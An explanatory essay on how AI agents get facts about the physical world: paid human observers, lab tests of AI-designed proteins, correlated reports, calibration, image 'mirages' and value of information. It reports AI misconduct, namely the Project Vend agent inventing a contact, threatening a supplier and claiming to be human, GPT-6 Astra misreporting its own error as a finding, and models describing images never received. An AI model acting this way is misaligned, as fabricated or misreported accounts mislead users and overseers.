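Software can already hire a person to do a physical task, often for tens of dollars, and there is no technical barrier to requesting an observation in the same way. It seldom does so now, probably in part because most agents work for someone who can count pigeons or check a fridge themselves.

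### Measuring what nobody can see

A person can count pigeons for an agent, but nobody can tell by looking whether two proteins stick together. A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids, folded into a shape. Some proteins bind to others, and many medicines work this way. To find out whether a new protein binds to its target, a laboratory has to make the protein and measure the binding.

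OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes such tests. In the main experiment, researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where a new protein should attach. The model wrote programs that designed the shapes of small proteins. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. The company Onava made and measured 322 of them.

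Onava found evidence of binding in 35, or about 11%. Every target had at least one success, but 羅 (2026), in *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*, a Taiwanese news report, shows how uneven they were, with 18 for one target and only one for another. GPT-6.2 also wrote new sequences for proteins that people already knew would bind, which mostly went better:

| What GPT-6.2 designed | Tested | Bound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
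| Shapes of new proteins, five targets | 322 | 35 | 11% |
| New sequences for small binding proteins, target MDM2 | 88 | 75 | 85% |
| The same, target VEGF-A | 42 | 26 | 62% |
| The same, target PD-1 | 59 | 8 | 14% |
| New sequences for the binding parts of small antibodies | 182 | 128 | 70% |

All 322 candidates in the first row had looked promising enough to make. The models couldn't distinguish the 35 that would bind from the 287 that wouldn't, so the laboratory had to find out.

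A better system might have predicted some of the failures. *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported a success rate of 19%. That was a separate experiment, so the comparison is loose. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave two Claude models written guidance and access to specialised open-source programs, then let them make every design decision. Of the 1,320 designs with usable measurements, 354 (27%) bound. Among the designs that Claude had ranked first for a target, 49% bound.

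Claude's rankings therefore contained information about which designs would work, but about half of the designs it ranked highest still failed. The 287 failures in OpenAI's test likewise show what one particular set of programs couldn't predict. Some of those results might have been predictable from existing data, and the rest required a measurement.

None of this puts an AI at much of a disadvantage to a biologist, who can't see or feel the proteins binding either and reads the result from an instrument. Hands are useful for preparing the samples, but a person and a model get the result in much the same form.

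The observation is also narrow, because binding doesn't show that a protein is stable, avoids binding to other proteins, has the desired effect in the body or is safe. The paper lists all of these as still to be tested.

### The price of not being there

Second-hand observations are slow. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how the company connected GPT-5, an earlier model, to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins outside living cells. The model designed a batch of experiments, the robots ran it, and the model used the results to design the next batch. This is the same loop as nudging a ball towards a line, but three rounds took two months.

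Despite the delay, the loop cut the cost of producing one test protein by 40% compared with the best earlier result. A mixture that works in March will probably work in April, so old measurements remain useful. An agent that asks how long the queue is outside a shop has a much harder problem, because the queue will have changed by the time somebody accepts the job, walks there and sends a photograph.

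The cost of hiring people is easier to estimate than the cost of using laboratories. The median listing in the February snapshot offered $25 per worker, which is cheap for one fact but expensive for many. A sighted person picks up thousands of such facts for free on the way to work, while an agent has to decide whether each observation is worth buying. GPT-5's results came from more than 36,000 reactions, partly because single experiments in biology are noisy and may mislead. People also had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedures.

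GPT-5 could learn some things without the laboratory. Once OpenAI gave it a computer to analyse data and a browser to find papers, many of its suggestions immediately beat the previous best for small volumes. Reading other people's measurements is much cheaper than commissioning new ones. But published results can mislead, because most of these mixtures produce far more protein in a test tube than in the tiny wells of an automated plate, where there is less oxygen and the liquid mixes less well.

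A hired observer also tends to answer only the question asked. Someone paid to count pigeons may not mention that the square is closed for repairs, which a person who went there for their own reasons would almost certainly notice. An agent can pay for an answer to any question it thinks of, but this does little to reveal what it hasn't thought to ask about. It can reduce the problem by asking for a video instead of a number, or by asking an open question. The Decoder found a listing that made an open request, offering $5 for photos of things an AI would find "fascinating or confusing". The result of such a request depends on the worker's judgement of what is worth noticing.

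The report may also be false. In the May snapshot, 37% of listings called for photographs, 27% for video and 11% for proof of location. Such proof makes lying harder, but a photograph may be old, taken somewhere else or generated by software. A worker whose payment depends on the proof has a reason to make it look right, whatever they found.

Genuine evidence can still suggest something untrue. In October, someone stood in a square in Budapest for two hours holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." A photograph shows that the person held the sign, but not that the sign was accurate. The idea and the $70 payment came from Peter Weiler, an artist who wanted to try the platform.

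### Two reports or the same report twice

An AI can guard against a bad report by asking someone else, but this helps less if the second person could have made the same mistake for the same reason.

Suppose an agent is choosing a café for someone who uses a wheelchair and needs to know whether there is a step at the door. It starts with no idea, so the odds that the entrance is step-free are 1 to 1. It hires Ana, who answers questions like this correctly 80% of the time, whatever the truth is. She reports that there is no step. The agent can update the odds with Bayes' rule:

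odds after = odds before × P(report if true) / P(report if false)

Ana would give this report 80% of the time if the entrance were step-free and 20% of the time if it weren't. Starting from even odds, her report makes the odds that the entrance is step-free 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%.

The agent then hires Ben, who is just as reliable. He makes his own visit and also reports no step. His report multiplies the odds by 4 again, making them 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

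Now suppose Ana and Ben stayed home and copied the answer from the café's website, which is right 80% of the time. Once the agent has Ana's answer, Ben's is certain to match it whether or not there is a step, so his report multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves them at 4 to 1. Ten more people copying the same website wouldn't change the odds either.

Usually the agent won't know which of these happened. If s is the probability that both answers came from one source, two matching reports give:

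odds after = [0.8s + 0.64(1 − s)] / [0.2s + 0.04(1 − s)]

If two independent reporters are each right 80% of the time, the chance that both are right is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

| Chance of a shared source | Odds after two matching reports | Probability of no step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 25% | 8.5 to 1 | 89% |
| 50% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
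| 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Even a one in four chance that the second person copied the first nearly halves the factor by which the second report multiplies the odds. The agent can lower that chance by asking each person for their own photograph of the door, taken that day, and by not telling either of them what the other said. It can also look for disagreements. Two independent reporters who are each right 80% of the time would disagree on 32% of questions, so the chance of their agreeing on 20 in a row is less than 1 in 2,000. If Ana and Ben never disagree, either they are right much more than 80% of the time or they are getting their answers from the same source.

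Anthropic's protein tests applied the same idea by having two companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, make the proteins separately and measure them in different ways. Neither saw the other's data or knew how Claude had ranked a design, so neither could lean towards an expected answer. The companies defined "binder" slightly differently, and Shanehsazzadeh had to go back to Twist's raw data to label its results. Adaptyv's results also included 61 designs that it couldn't produce, and any of these that reached the binding test counted as failing to bind. An agent told only that a design had failed would not know whether the protein didn't bind or had never been produced.

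The two companies still shared a source of error. One of the original 16 targets clumped together under the test conditions and stuck to the sensors in both laboratories, regardless of which design was being tested. The results were clearly useless, so Anthropic left that target out. If the problem had been less obvious, both laboratories might have reported binding that had nothing to do with the designs, and their agreement would have seemed to confirm it.

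Combining several computer programs has similar limits. Claude ranked its designs with three prediction programs, two of which were versions of the same one. On earlier laboratory data, the best single program scored 0.62 at ranking true binders above failures, where 1 is perfect, and all three together scored 0.66. That small gain is about what you would expect if the programs make many of the same mistakes.

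A better check is to ask a question whose answer is already known. Where it could, Adaptyv measured Claude's designs alongside proteins known to bind. None of the designs for one target bound, but the known binder did, so the test was working and the designs had failed. An agent could check a hired observer the same way, by also asking about a door it already has reliable information on.

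## Whether models notice what they are missing

An agent will pay someone to look at a café door only if it recognizes that it can't see the door. In spring 2025, an agent running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office lost track of a more basic fact, that it had no body, and told customers it would deliver their orders in person.

### A shopkeeper in a blazer

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, which staff nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop for about a month. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over a messaging service. Its instructions included the words "You are a digital agent" and explained that people at Andon Labs, the company that later ran the drone test, could restock or inspect the shop for an hourly fee.

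On 31 March, Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody by that name worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have gone in person to sign its contract at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, and Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

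Claudius recovered without working out what had gone wrong. It was 1 April, and its notes described a meeting where security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. That meeting never happened either, but Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or exactly how it ended.

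The episode shows that a model can have a correct statement about its own limits in its instructions and still act against it, though one day with an old model can't show how often this happens. Models can also produce such statements themselves. When Xu, Peng and colleagues asked models to rate smells, the models at first refused, saying they had no biological body, yet GPT-4 still wrote about the instruction manuals it had "seen".

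Anthropic's later *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a second phase, in which the shop used newer models and better tools and began to make money. The report mentions no repeat of the confusion about having a body, but it describes several occasions when Claudius lacked a fact and carried on anyway. For example, after an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, though it did not know who they were.

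Anthropic had also given Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. An employee proposed a contract for a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them about a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. Cash was not a very independent check on Claudius, because it ran on the same underlying model and, as Anthropic notes, shared many of its blind spots.

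A fixed procedure helped more. Anthropic instructed Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before replying to a request for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. This works around a blind spot because the agent makes the check whether or not it notices that it is missing anything, though someone else has to know which check to require.

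### Three separate abilities

Suppose someone asks a model, "Is the needle in the red?" and forgets to attach the photograph of the pressure gauge. A good response depends on three abilities:

1. Stating a general limit: the model can say that it sees nothing unless someone sends it an image.
2. Recognising that a particular question falls under the limit: this question needs an image, and none has arrived.
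3. Changing course: the model asks for the photograph instead of describing the needle.

A model can have one of these abilities without the next. In an example unrelated to bodies, Claudius recognised a problem in its shop but didn't change its behaviour for long. An employee asked why it offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and later announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

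### What calibration measures

Whether a model recognises a gap in its knowledge depends partly on how confident it is in its answers. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when it is 90% confident, it should be right about 90% of the time.

Imagine three people who take the same quiz of 100 questions and give identical answers. On the 50 easier questions they get 45 right, which is 90%. On the 50 harder ones they get 30 right, or 60%. They differ only in how confident they say they are. To measure the mismatch, group the answers by stated confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving bigger groups more weight:

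calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. The last two rows of the table show what happens if each person withholds every answer they are less than 70% sure of.

| | Calibrated | Overconfident | Says 75% every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the easier questions | 90% | 99% | 75% |
| Confidence on the harder questions | 60% | 90% | 75% |
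| Calibration error, in percentage points | 0 | 19.5 | 0 |
| Answers withheld | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answers given | 5 | 25 | 25 |

The calibrated person avoids 20 wrong answers but also withholds 30 right ones, which is worthwhile only if mistakes do serious harm. The overconfident person withholds nothing, and would also have less reason to look for evidence before answering. The person who always says 75% is perfectly calibrated overall but can't tell which answers need checking. A model that ends every reply with the same warning about having no body has much the same problem.

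Early results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large models' confidence closely matched how often they were right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, provided the questions came in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict the probability that they would know an answer. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, though the probabilities were less well calibrated. The models gave higher probabilities when they were shown a relevant document, as they should if their predictions depend on what information they have.

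### Questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models would abstain, meaning decline to give a definite answer, when that was the right response. The questions came from 20 datasets. Some had no known answer, while others left out a necessary detail, rested on a false premise or needed more recent information.

Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining. Additional training in reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training is supposed to help.

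OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests that models behave this way because tests usually reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will tend to outscore one that sometimes abstains. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would be worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

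A model may also recognise a problem and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the internal states of reasoning models reflect whether a problem can be solved, even when the models don't decline the unsolvable ones. If so, such a model lacks only the last of the three abilities. That would be fairly good news, because developers would only have to teach the model to act on a gap it already detects.

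The models in these two studies are from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may be out of date. Most of the questions don't concern the senses. Tests with missing or altered pictures are more relevant.

### Pictures that never arrived

Withholding a picture is a convenient way to study a missing sense because the researcher knows exactly what the model didn't receive. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) replaced photographs with all-black images and prompted a model to judge whether a written description fitted. For a description of basketball players, the model's explanation included "The image shows two individuals wearing basketball jerseys". For another black image, its output described a person washing dishes at a sink.

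*Mirage Probes* (2026) defines a mirage as an answer that appears to rest on an image when there is no image. It adds that a model may do the same thing when it has an image, by ignoring it and answering from the wording of the question. Nobody can tell this from the answer alone, so the study compares each answer with the one the model gives without the image.

A mirage is also hard to detect because the answer may be correct. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Asadi and colleagues, who coined the term. On three tests that were supposed to require images, at least one leading model answered three-quarters of the questions correctly without them. A high score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that a model used the images.

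Ahmed and colleagues ran a more systematic test with 1,000 questions from ten areas, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. They showed each question with four different inputs:

- the right image
- a completely black image
- a different image of the same kind, such as another X-ray
- an unrelated image.

An AI judge compared each response with a caption of the image the model had actually received, so it didn't count a response as a mirage if the model pointed out the mistake or described the unrelated image accurately. Across ten openly available models, some of which the researchers trained more than once, the rate of mirages on the three unsuitable inputs ranged from 45% to 88%. Some of the models were fairly small, such as a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, so the range may not apply to today's best models. But Asadi and colleagues had found that leading systems also described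 images they had never received.

*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested a smaller omission. Models saw images with an essential part edited out, such as the needle of a pressure gauge or the front wheels of a wheelchair, and had to say whether the part was there. They were right 94% to 100% of the time on the original images, but often said the removed part was visible in the edited ones. Three people who didn't know which images had been edited answered "not visible" for 98% of the edited ones.

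The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell edited images from originals using the internal activity of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Given one of each, the probe would pick out the edited image about 89% to 94% of the time. The model itself, after reasoning about the question, answered correctly for only 29% of the edited images. When the researchers shifted its internal activity in the direction associated with edited images, its average accuracy across edited and original images rose from 63% to 72%.

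The probe may have learned to spot traces of the editing software rather than the missing needle, so the study warns against treating this as another case of a model detecting an absence without acting on it. The improvement from 63% to 72% is slightly better evidence, but most of the errors remained.

### Why training leaves the problem alone

Ahmed and colleagues argue that mirages follow from the way developers train these models. Let Q be a question, V the image that goes with it and A the answer. The information that the image adds, once the question is known, is:

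I(A;V|Q) = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V)

Training pushes a model to give the correct answer a high probability. Ahmed and colleagues prove that, on this measure, the best model that ignores images does worse than the best model that uses them by exactly I(A;V|Q), the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. The difference is tiny when the answer can be guessed from the question alone.

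Suppose a model is trained on questions about the colour of the fire engine in a photograph, and every fire engine is either red or yellow. If the two colours are equally common, the image supplies 1 bit of information about the answer. If 90% are red, it supplies about 0.47 bits, and if 99% are red, only about 0.08. A model that always answers "red" then does almost as well as one that uses the image, so training does little to favour using it.

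A second reason is that ordinary training data contain no questions with a blank or mismatched image, so training never penalises a bad response to one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model responds as if it had filled in the most likely image for the question. They add that people tend to collect images that show something noteworthy, which would explain why models tend to invent alarming findings.

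To fix this, they first train the part of the model that passes on visual information to match questions with the right images. They then train the model on 3,000 questions, each with all four kinds of input, to decline whenever the image is unsuitable. On the 1,000 test questions, which shared no images or wording with the training questions, mirages fell to between 3% and 18%, and to zero for black images. On a separate test that the models hadn't trained on, the rate fell from 38% to 5%.

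Most of the remaining mirages involved a different image of the same kind, such as somebody else's X-ray. People find these hard too, and two human checkers disagreed about 46 of 140 such responses, compared with 13 of 140 for black images. The training also made models decline some questions that came with the right image. Across four training runs of the same model, this happened between 3.5% and 25% of the time, and the highest rate would make a model of little use in a clinic.

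The researchers also tried training a model to refuse more generally, but this didn't produce the improvement. The model needed examples in which the question stayed the same and only the image changed. This is good evidence that recognising a particular gap is a separate skill from being willing to say "I can't tell". It also shows that developers can teach a model to recognise gaps, at least those they have thought of.

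### Judging their own work

On longer jobs, a model has to notice when something is wrong with its own results. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its staff's regular tasks, such as planning research and designing charts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set too low a limit on how much text they could produce (their token budget), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do.

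Astra could see the failures in its own data, but it still blamed the models when its own settings were at fault. It had correctly diagnosed a similar problem at least once, with the robot arm whose directions were reversed.

Epoch tested six newer models the following month. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that does this has little reason to look for what its first attempt left out.

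A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability didn't reduce a model's bias towards its own work and could make it worse. People favour their own work too, which is why publishers employ editors. An AI can also have an editor, but the case of Seymour Cash suggests that a copy of the same model is a poor choice.

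### Could a model see its gaps coming?

The best reason to think models notice what they are missing is that people have written so much about what a system without a body would lack. A language model has read philosophers on Mary's room, blind people's accounts of learning about colour, and engineers' complaints about robots that can't feel what they grip. Chalmers's thinker/talker could find out from text that there are colours it has never seen. Before starting a job, a model could use the same kind of text to list what a person on the spot would check, then ask about each item. For the route across the marble lobby, the list would probably include whether the floor was wet.

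Most of this writing may be too general to help a model notice what it is missing in a particular situation. "A system without a body can't feel friction" applies to every floor, so it doesn't help a model identify one that has just been mopped. A model might also know the general point but not make the connection without a prompt. Similarly, the 21 models were good at rating how words relate to the senses but often failed to list the same associations as people. The mirage results suggest a similar problem, since general training in refusal didn't help a model notice that it had the wrong image.

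Models might learn from failures what the general descriptions leave out. If a model's bad advice about a floor leads to an accident, someone can record it, and developers can add similar cases to the next model's training. Ahmed and colleagues did roughly this for missing images, using only 3,000 questions.

Learning from failures during use seems to be harder. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game, 10 or 30 times in a row. They had the rulebook, and Epoch encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. An experienced human player scored 20 out of 21. The models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored far lower and showed very little sign of improving.

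Careless play uses up the player's cards, which Epoch calls fatigue. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, and someone playing at random takes 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1. The models could see this fatigue every round, so hidden failures can't explain their poor play. They also tried few of the available decks, although most of their games were practice and didn't count towards the final score. A strategy guide from an experienced player initially gained them only 2 to 3.5 points, but Epoch later got a larger gain with a more specific guide.

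That result is from July 2026, and models have learned from repeated failure on other tasks, as GPT-6 Astra did with its piano program. The piano task may have been easier to learn from because the feedback identified particular mistakes. A low score at the end of a long game gives much less indication of which decision was bad.

Some errors produce no failure that the model could learn from. A camera can show a model that a ball has rolled off course. But if a model recommends the lobby route and the person on crutches slips, the conversation is probably already over. If the person gets across safely, the bad advice looks like good advice. Similarly, if a model answers correctly about an X-ray that never arrived, a test would count the answer as a success. Only someone who knows what the model did and didn't receive can distinguish these cases from real successes.

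That suggests testing anticipation directly. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) describes a test in which researchers withhold either the picture or the text and ask the model what it would answer if it had the missing part. They also run the model with both parts, so they can compare its prediction with the answer it actually gives. The same method would work for a building. A model could list what it expects a visitor to find in the lobby and say which of those things would change its advice, and then someone could visit and check.

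## When an agent would pay for an observation

An agent doesn't always have a reason to find out a fact it knows it is missing. An agent planning a route through a lobby for someone on crutches can ignore the colour of the walls, but a wet floor could change the route. Decision theorists measure this difference with the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do by observing before it chooses.

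### Shipping fruit it can't see

Suppose a software agent sells fruit and has to ship a crate today or hold it back. Shipping gains 10 if the fruit is ripe and loses 20 if it isn't, and holding gains nothing. The agent can't see the fruit, but from the supplier's records it correctly puts the chance of ripeness at 0.6. If it ships without looking, it expects:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

So it holds, and gets 0.

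Now suppose someone can open the crate and tell the agent with certainty whether the fruit is ripe. The agent will ship in the 60% of cases where it is ripe and hold in the rest, which gives it 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The observation is therefore worth 6 to the agent, even though it will never see the fruit itself.

A report that is right 90% of the time is worth less, because the agent will sometimes ship unripe fruit and sometimes hold ripe fruit:

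| Fruit | Report | Probability | Gain from shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe | "Ripe" | 0.54 | 10 |
| Unripe | "Ripe" | 0.04 | −20 |
| Ripe | "Unripe" | 0.06 | 10 |
| Unripe | "Unripe" | 0.36 | −20 |

If the agent ships only when the report is "ripe", it gains an average of 0.54 × 10 − 0.04 × 20 = 4.6. Also shipping when the report is "unripe" would add 0.06 × 10 − 0.36 × 20 = −6.6, so the agent holds after that report. The imperfect report is therefore worth 4.6, about three-quarters as much as perfect knowledge.

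### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this works in general. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about betting on a horse. One probability that the horse will win is based on the jockey alone, and another on the jockey and much else. Ayer asked why we should prefer the second if each is correct for the evidence it uses.

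Good's answer was that an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence first. Let P(k) be the probability that the observation has result k, and U(a|k) the expected utility of act a given that result. An agent that chooses without looking has to pick one act for every result, so the best it can expect is:

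max over a of Σ P(k) U(a|k)

An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result:

Σ P(k) × [max over a of U(a|k)]

If a\* is the best single act, then for every result k, the best act for that result is at least as good as a\*, since a\* is one of the options. Weighting each comparison by P(k) and summing shows that the second quantity is at least as large as the first. It is strictly larger if some possible result would make another act better than a\*. In the fruit example, a\* is holding, and the report "ripe" makes shipping better.

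Frank Ramsey had earlier proved a similar result in a note he never published, and Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

Good also applied the theorem to evidence an agent already has. He treated this evidence as a kind of record and consulting it as an observation, worth making if it takes almost no effort. The agent planning a route across the marble lobby therefore has a reason to review what it knows about wet marble, as well as to ask about the floor.

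### Being too sure to look

The agent works out the value of an observation from its own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose four agents face the same crate, whose true chance of being ripe is 60%, but differ in how confident they are:

| Confidence that the fruit is ripe | Choice without looking | Value the agent puts on a perfect observation | Value by the true odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold | 1 | 6 |
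| 60% | Hold | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | Ship | 2 | 8 |
| 99% | Ship | 0.2 | 8 |

The agent that is 99% sure expects 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7 from shipping without looking and 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 from looking first, so it would pay at most 0.2 to look. In fact, it would average −2 without looking and 6 if it looked first. If an inspection costs 3, only the agent with the correct odds buys one.

The 90% reliable report is worth nothing to the most confident agent. After hearing "unripe", the agent would still be about 92% sure that the fruit was ripe, and would ship it.

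All four agents lack sight, but only one has good reason, by its own estimates, to pay for the inspection. A person standing next to the crate who was 99% sure wouldn't bother to open it either. So the gap in knowledge persists here because of misplaced confidence, and the evidence on how well models judge their own confidence is mixed.

### When looking costs something

Good's theorem covers free evidence. When an observation has a price, the agent should compare that price with the observation's value. If the units are dollars, the perfect observation of the fruit is worth buying at $5, but the 90% report isn't. Neither is worth the $25 that a typical listing on RentAHuman offered in February, though both would be for a shipment ten times the size. The agent should also take any delay into account.

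Current models are not good at this comparison. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that agents tend to call tools, such as search, indiscriminately, even when they could have answered directly. Telling them to make fewer calls gave limited control, and on hard tasks accuracy fell a lot for each call avoided. The study also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states to predict whether a call was necessary, and concluded that the models already know when to call tools. If that's right, they have information about when they need help but use it poorly.

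*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) likewise found that models' decisions about calling a tool fell short of the best possible ones. It separates whether the model needs help, whether the tool would provide it, and whether the help is worth the price. An agent can be right that it needs help and still waste money on a source that can't provide it, for example by paying a colour-blind inspector to check whether bananas are green.

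Developers can also calculate outside the model whether an observation is worth making. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh the expected benefit of asking the user a question against the burden of answering it. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules, and its advantage was largest when the burden was high.

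### When looking does harm

Even free information can leave you worse off if looking changes something besides what you know. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Reading a plot summary first would be free and informative, but it would ruin the novel. Good's proof assumes that an act is worth the same in a given situation whether or not you have looked, whereas reading the novel is worth less once you know the plot.

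Other people can cause the same problem. In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes she predicts you would choose without any evidence. If she is reliable, you can expect to get the dollar. Someone then offers you a note saying which box the dollar is in, and you are 90% confident that the note is right. If you read the note, you will follow it, and your expected winnings will drop to 90 cents.

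Markets provide less contrived cases. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that traders can be worse off if somebody announces an outcome before they trade. Two farmers who don't know whose crop will fail can agree to share the loss, but once a forecast shows whose it will be, the other farmer has no reason to agree. On a smaller scale, a fruit seller may raise the price after seeing that a buyer has inspected a crate and still wants it.

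In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) tested whether language models notice when looking has consequences. The models played 60 short stories in which they could read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Under one rule, whatever they had read stayed true. In one story, a dance can go ahead only if a golden dragon head is on the troupe's van, and there is a 70% chance that nobody loaded it. The model can go back and load it, unless it has looked at a photograph showing the head still on its stand. Looking first cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

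In the 30 stories with a trap of this kind, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the harmful record 56% of the time, GPT-6 Luna 39% and DeepSeek Flash 4%. Sonnet succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 91% for the best possible play. It seemed to understand the rule, because when it tried a change that its reading had blocked, it nearly always predicted that the change would fail.

Zhang then put the same note under every record, warning that reading that record could make some changes impossible. The note didn't identify the harmful record, yet Sonnet's rate of reading it fell to 1%, and Sonnet still read the records it needed. Sonnet had the ability to avoid the harmful record but often didn't use it without a prompt, just as models could rate abstract associations that they didn't list.

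Some observations remove an option the agent had before. A laboratory test may destroy the only sample, so no other test can be run on it. Opening a message may send a read receipt, so the agent can no longer read it without the sender knowing. An agent that has learned to gather information first and think later will do badly in such cases.

### Possibilities that aren't on the list

Good's proof has a more serious limit for an agent with gaps it doesn't know about, because the proof starts from a list of everything that might be true and everything the observation might show. The fruit agent's list has two entries, ripe and unripe. If the crate also contains a pest that will spread through the customer's warehouse, the agent can't put a value on discovering the pest because it has never considered that possibility.

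Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this limited awareness. On their definition, an agent is aware of a possibility only if it could take that possibility into account in the decision without more evidence or reflection. Someone can be unaware of fruit flies because they have never heard of them, or because they know all about them but didn't think of them this morning. So the definition covers the model that can explain why wet marble is slippery but doesn't consider this when choosing a route.

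*Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, proposes a rule for updating beliefs when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, rather than ruling out old ones as in ordinary learning. Columbus, for example, could plan for sinking, turning back or reaching India, but he couldn't have listed the discovery of a new continent. The rule lowers the probabilities of the old possibilities by the same proportion to make room for the new one. If the fruit agent gives the pest a probability of 10%, the probability of ripe fruit falls from 60% to 54% and that of unripe fruit from 40% to 36%, so ripe is still one and a half times as likely as unripe.

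Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails whenever the new possibility bears on the old ones. In their example, you see your partner go into your best friend's house after saying she had to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. This makes an affair less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, so the old proportions change. The fruit agent would face the same problem if it had judged ripeness by the days since picking and then learned about refrigerated lorries. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that there is a general rule for such cases.

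### Preparing for surprises in general

An agent can expect to be surprised without knowing by what. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds an entry to the list of outcomes that means "none of the above". In one example, a patient chooses between an established medicine and a new one that tests show to be more effective. Each may succeed, fail or do something nobody has thought of, which makes nine combinations, and the patient can fully describe only four of them. The patient's choices reveal how likely they think an unknown outcome is and how much they fear or welcome it.

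The fruit agent could do the same. Suppose it is 90% sure that the fruit is ripe and has no other worries. Shipping is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and a perfect observation adds only 2. Now suppose it sets aside 10% for something it hasn't thought of, at an average loss of 50 if it ships:

0.81 × 10 − 0.09 × 20 − 0.10 × 50 = 1.3

The agent would still ship the crate without an inspection. But an inspection that also caught the surprise would let it hold the crate at no loss, for an expected gain of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The inspection is now worth 6.8, more than three times as much as before. A yes-or-no answer about ripeness wouldn't be enough, because most of the inspection's value comes from revealing things the agent didn't know to ask about.

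Steele and Stefánsson suggest that the 10% and the 50 could come from past experience, since people learn that new or complicated situations tend to contain things they haven't considered. They compare this to defensive driving, which helps with potholes you can't see. Their main example is the proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried that at scale, so a policymaker might decide against it even if they expect it to do well in every case they can describe.

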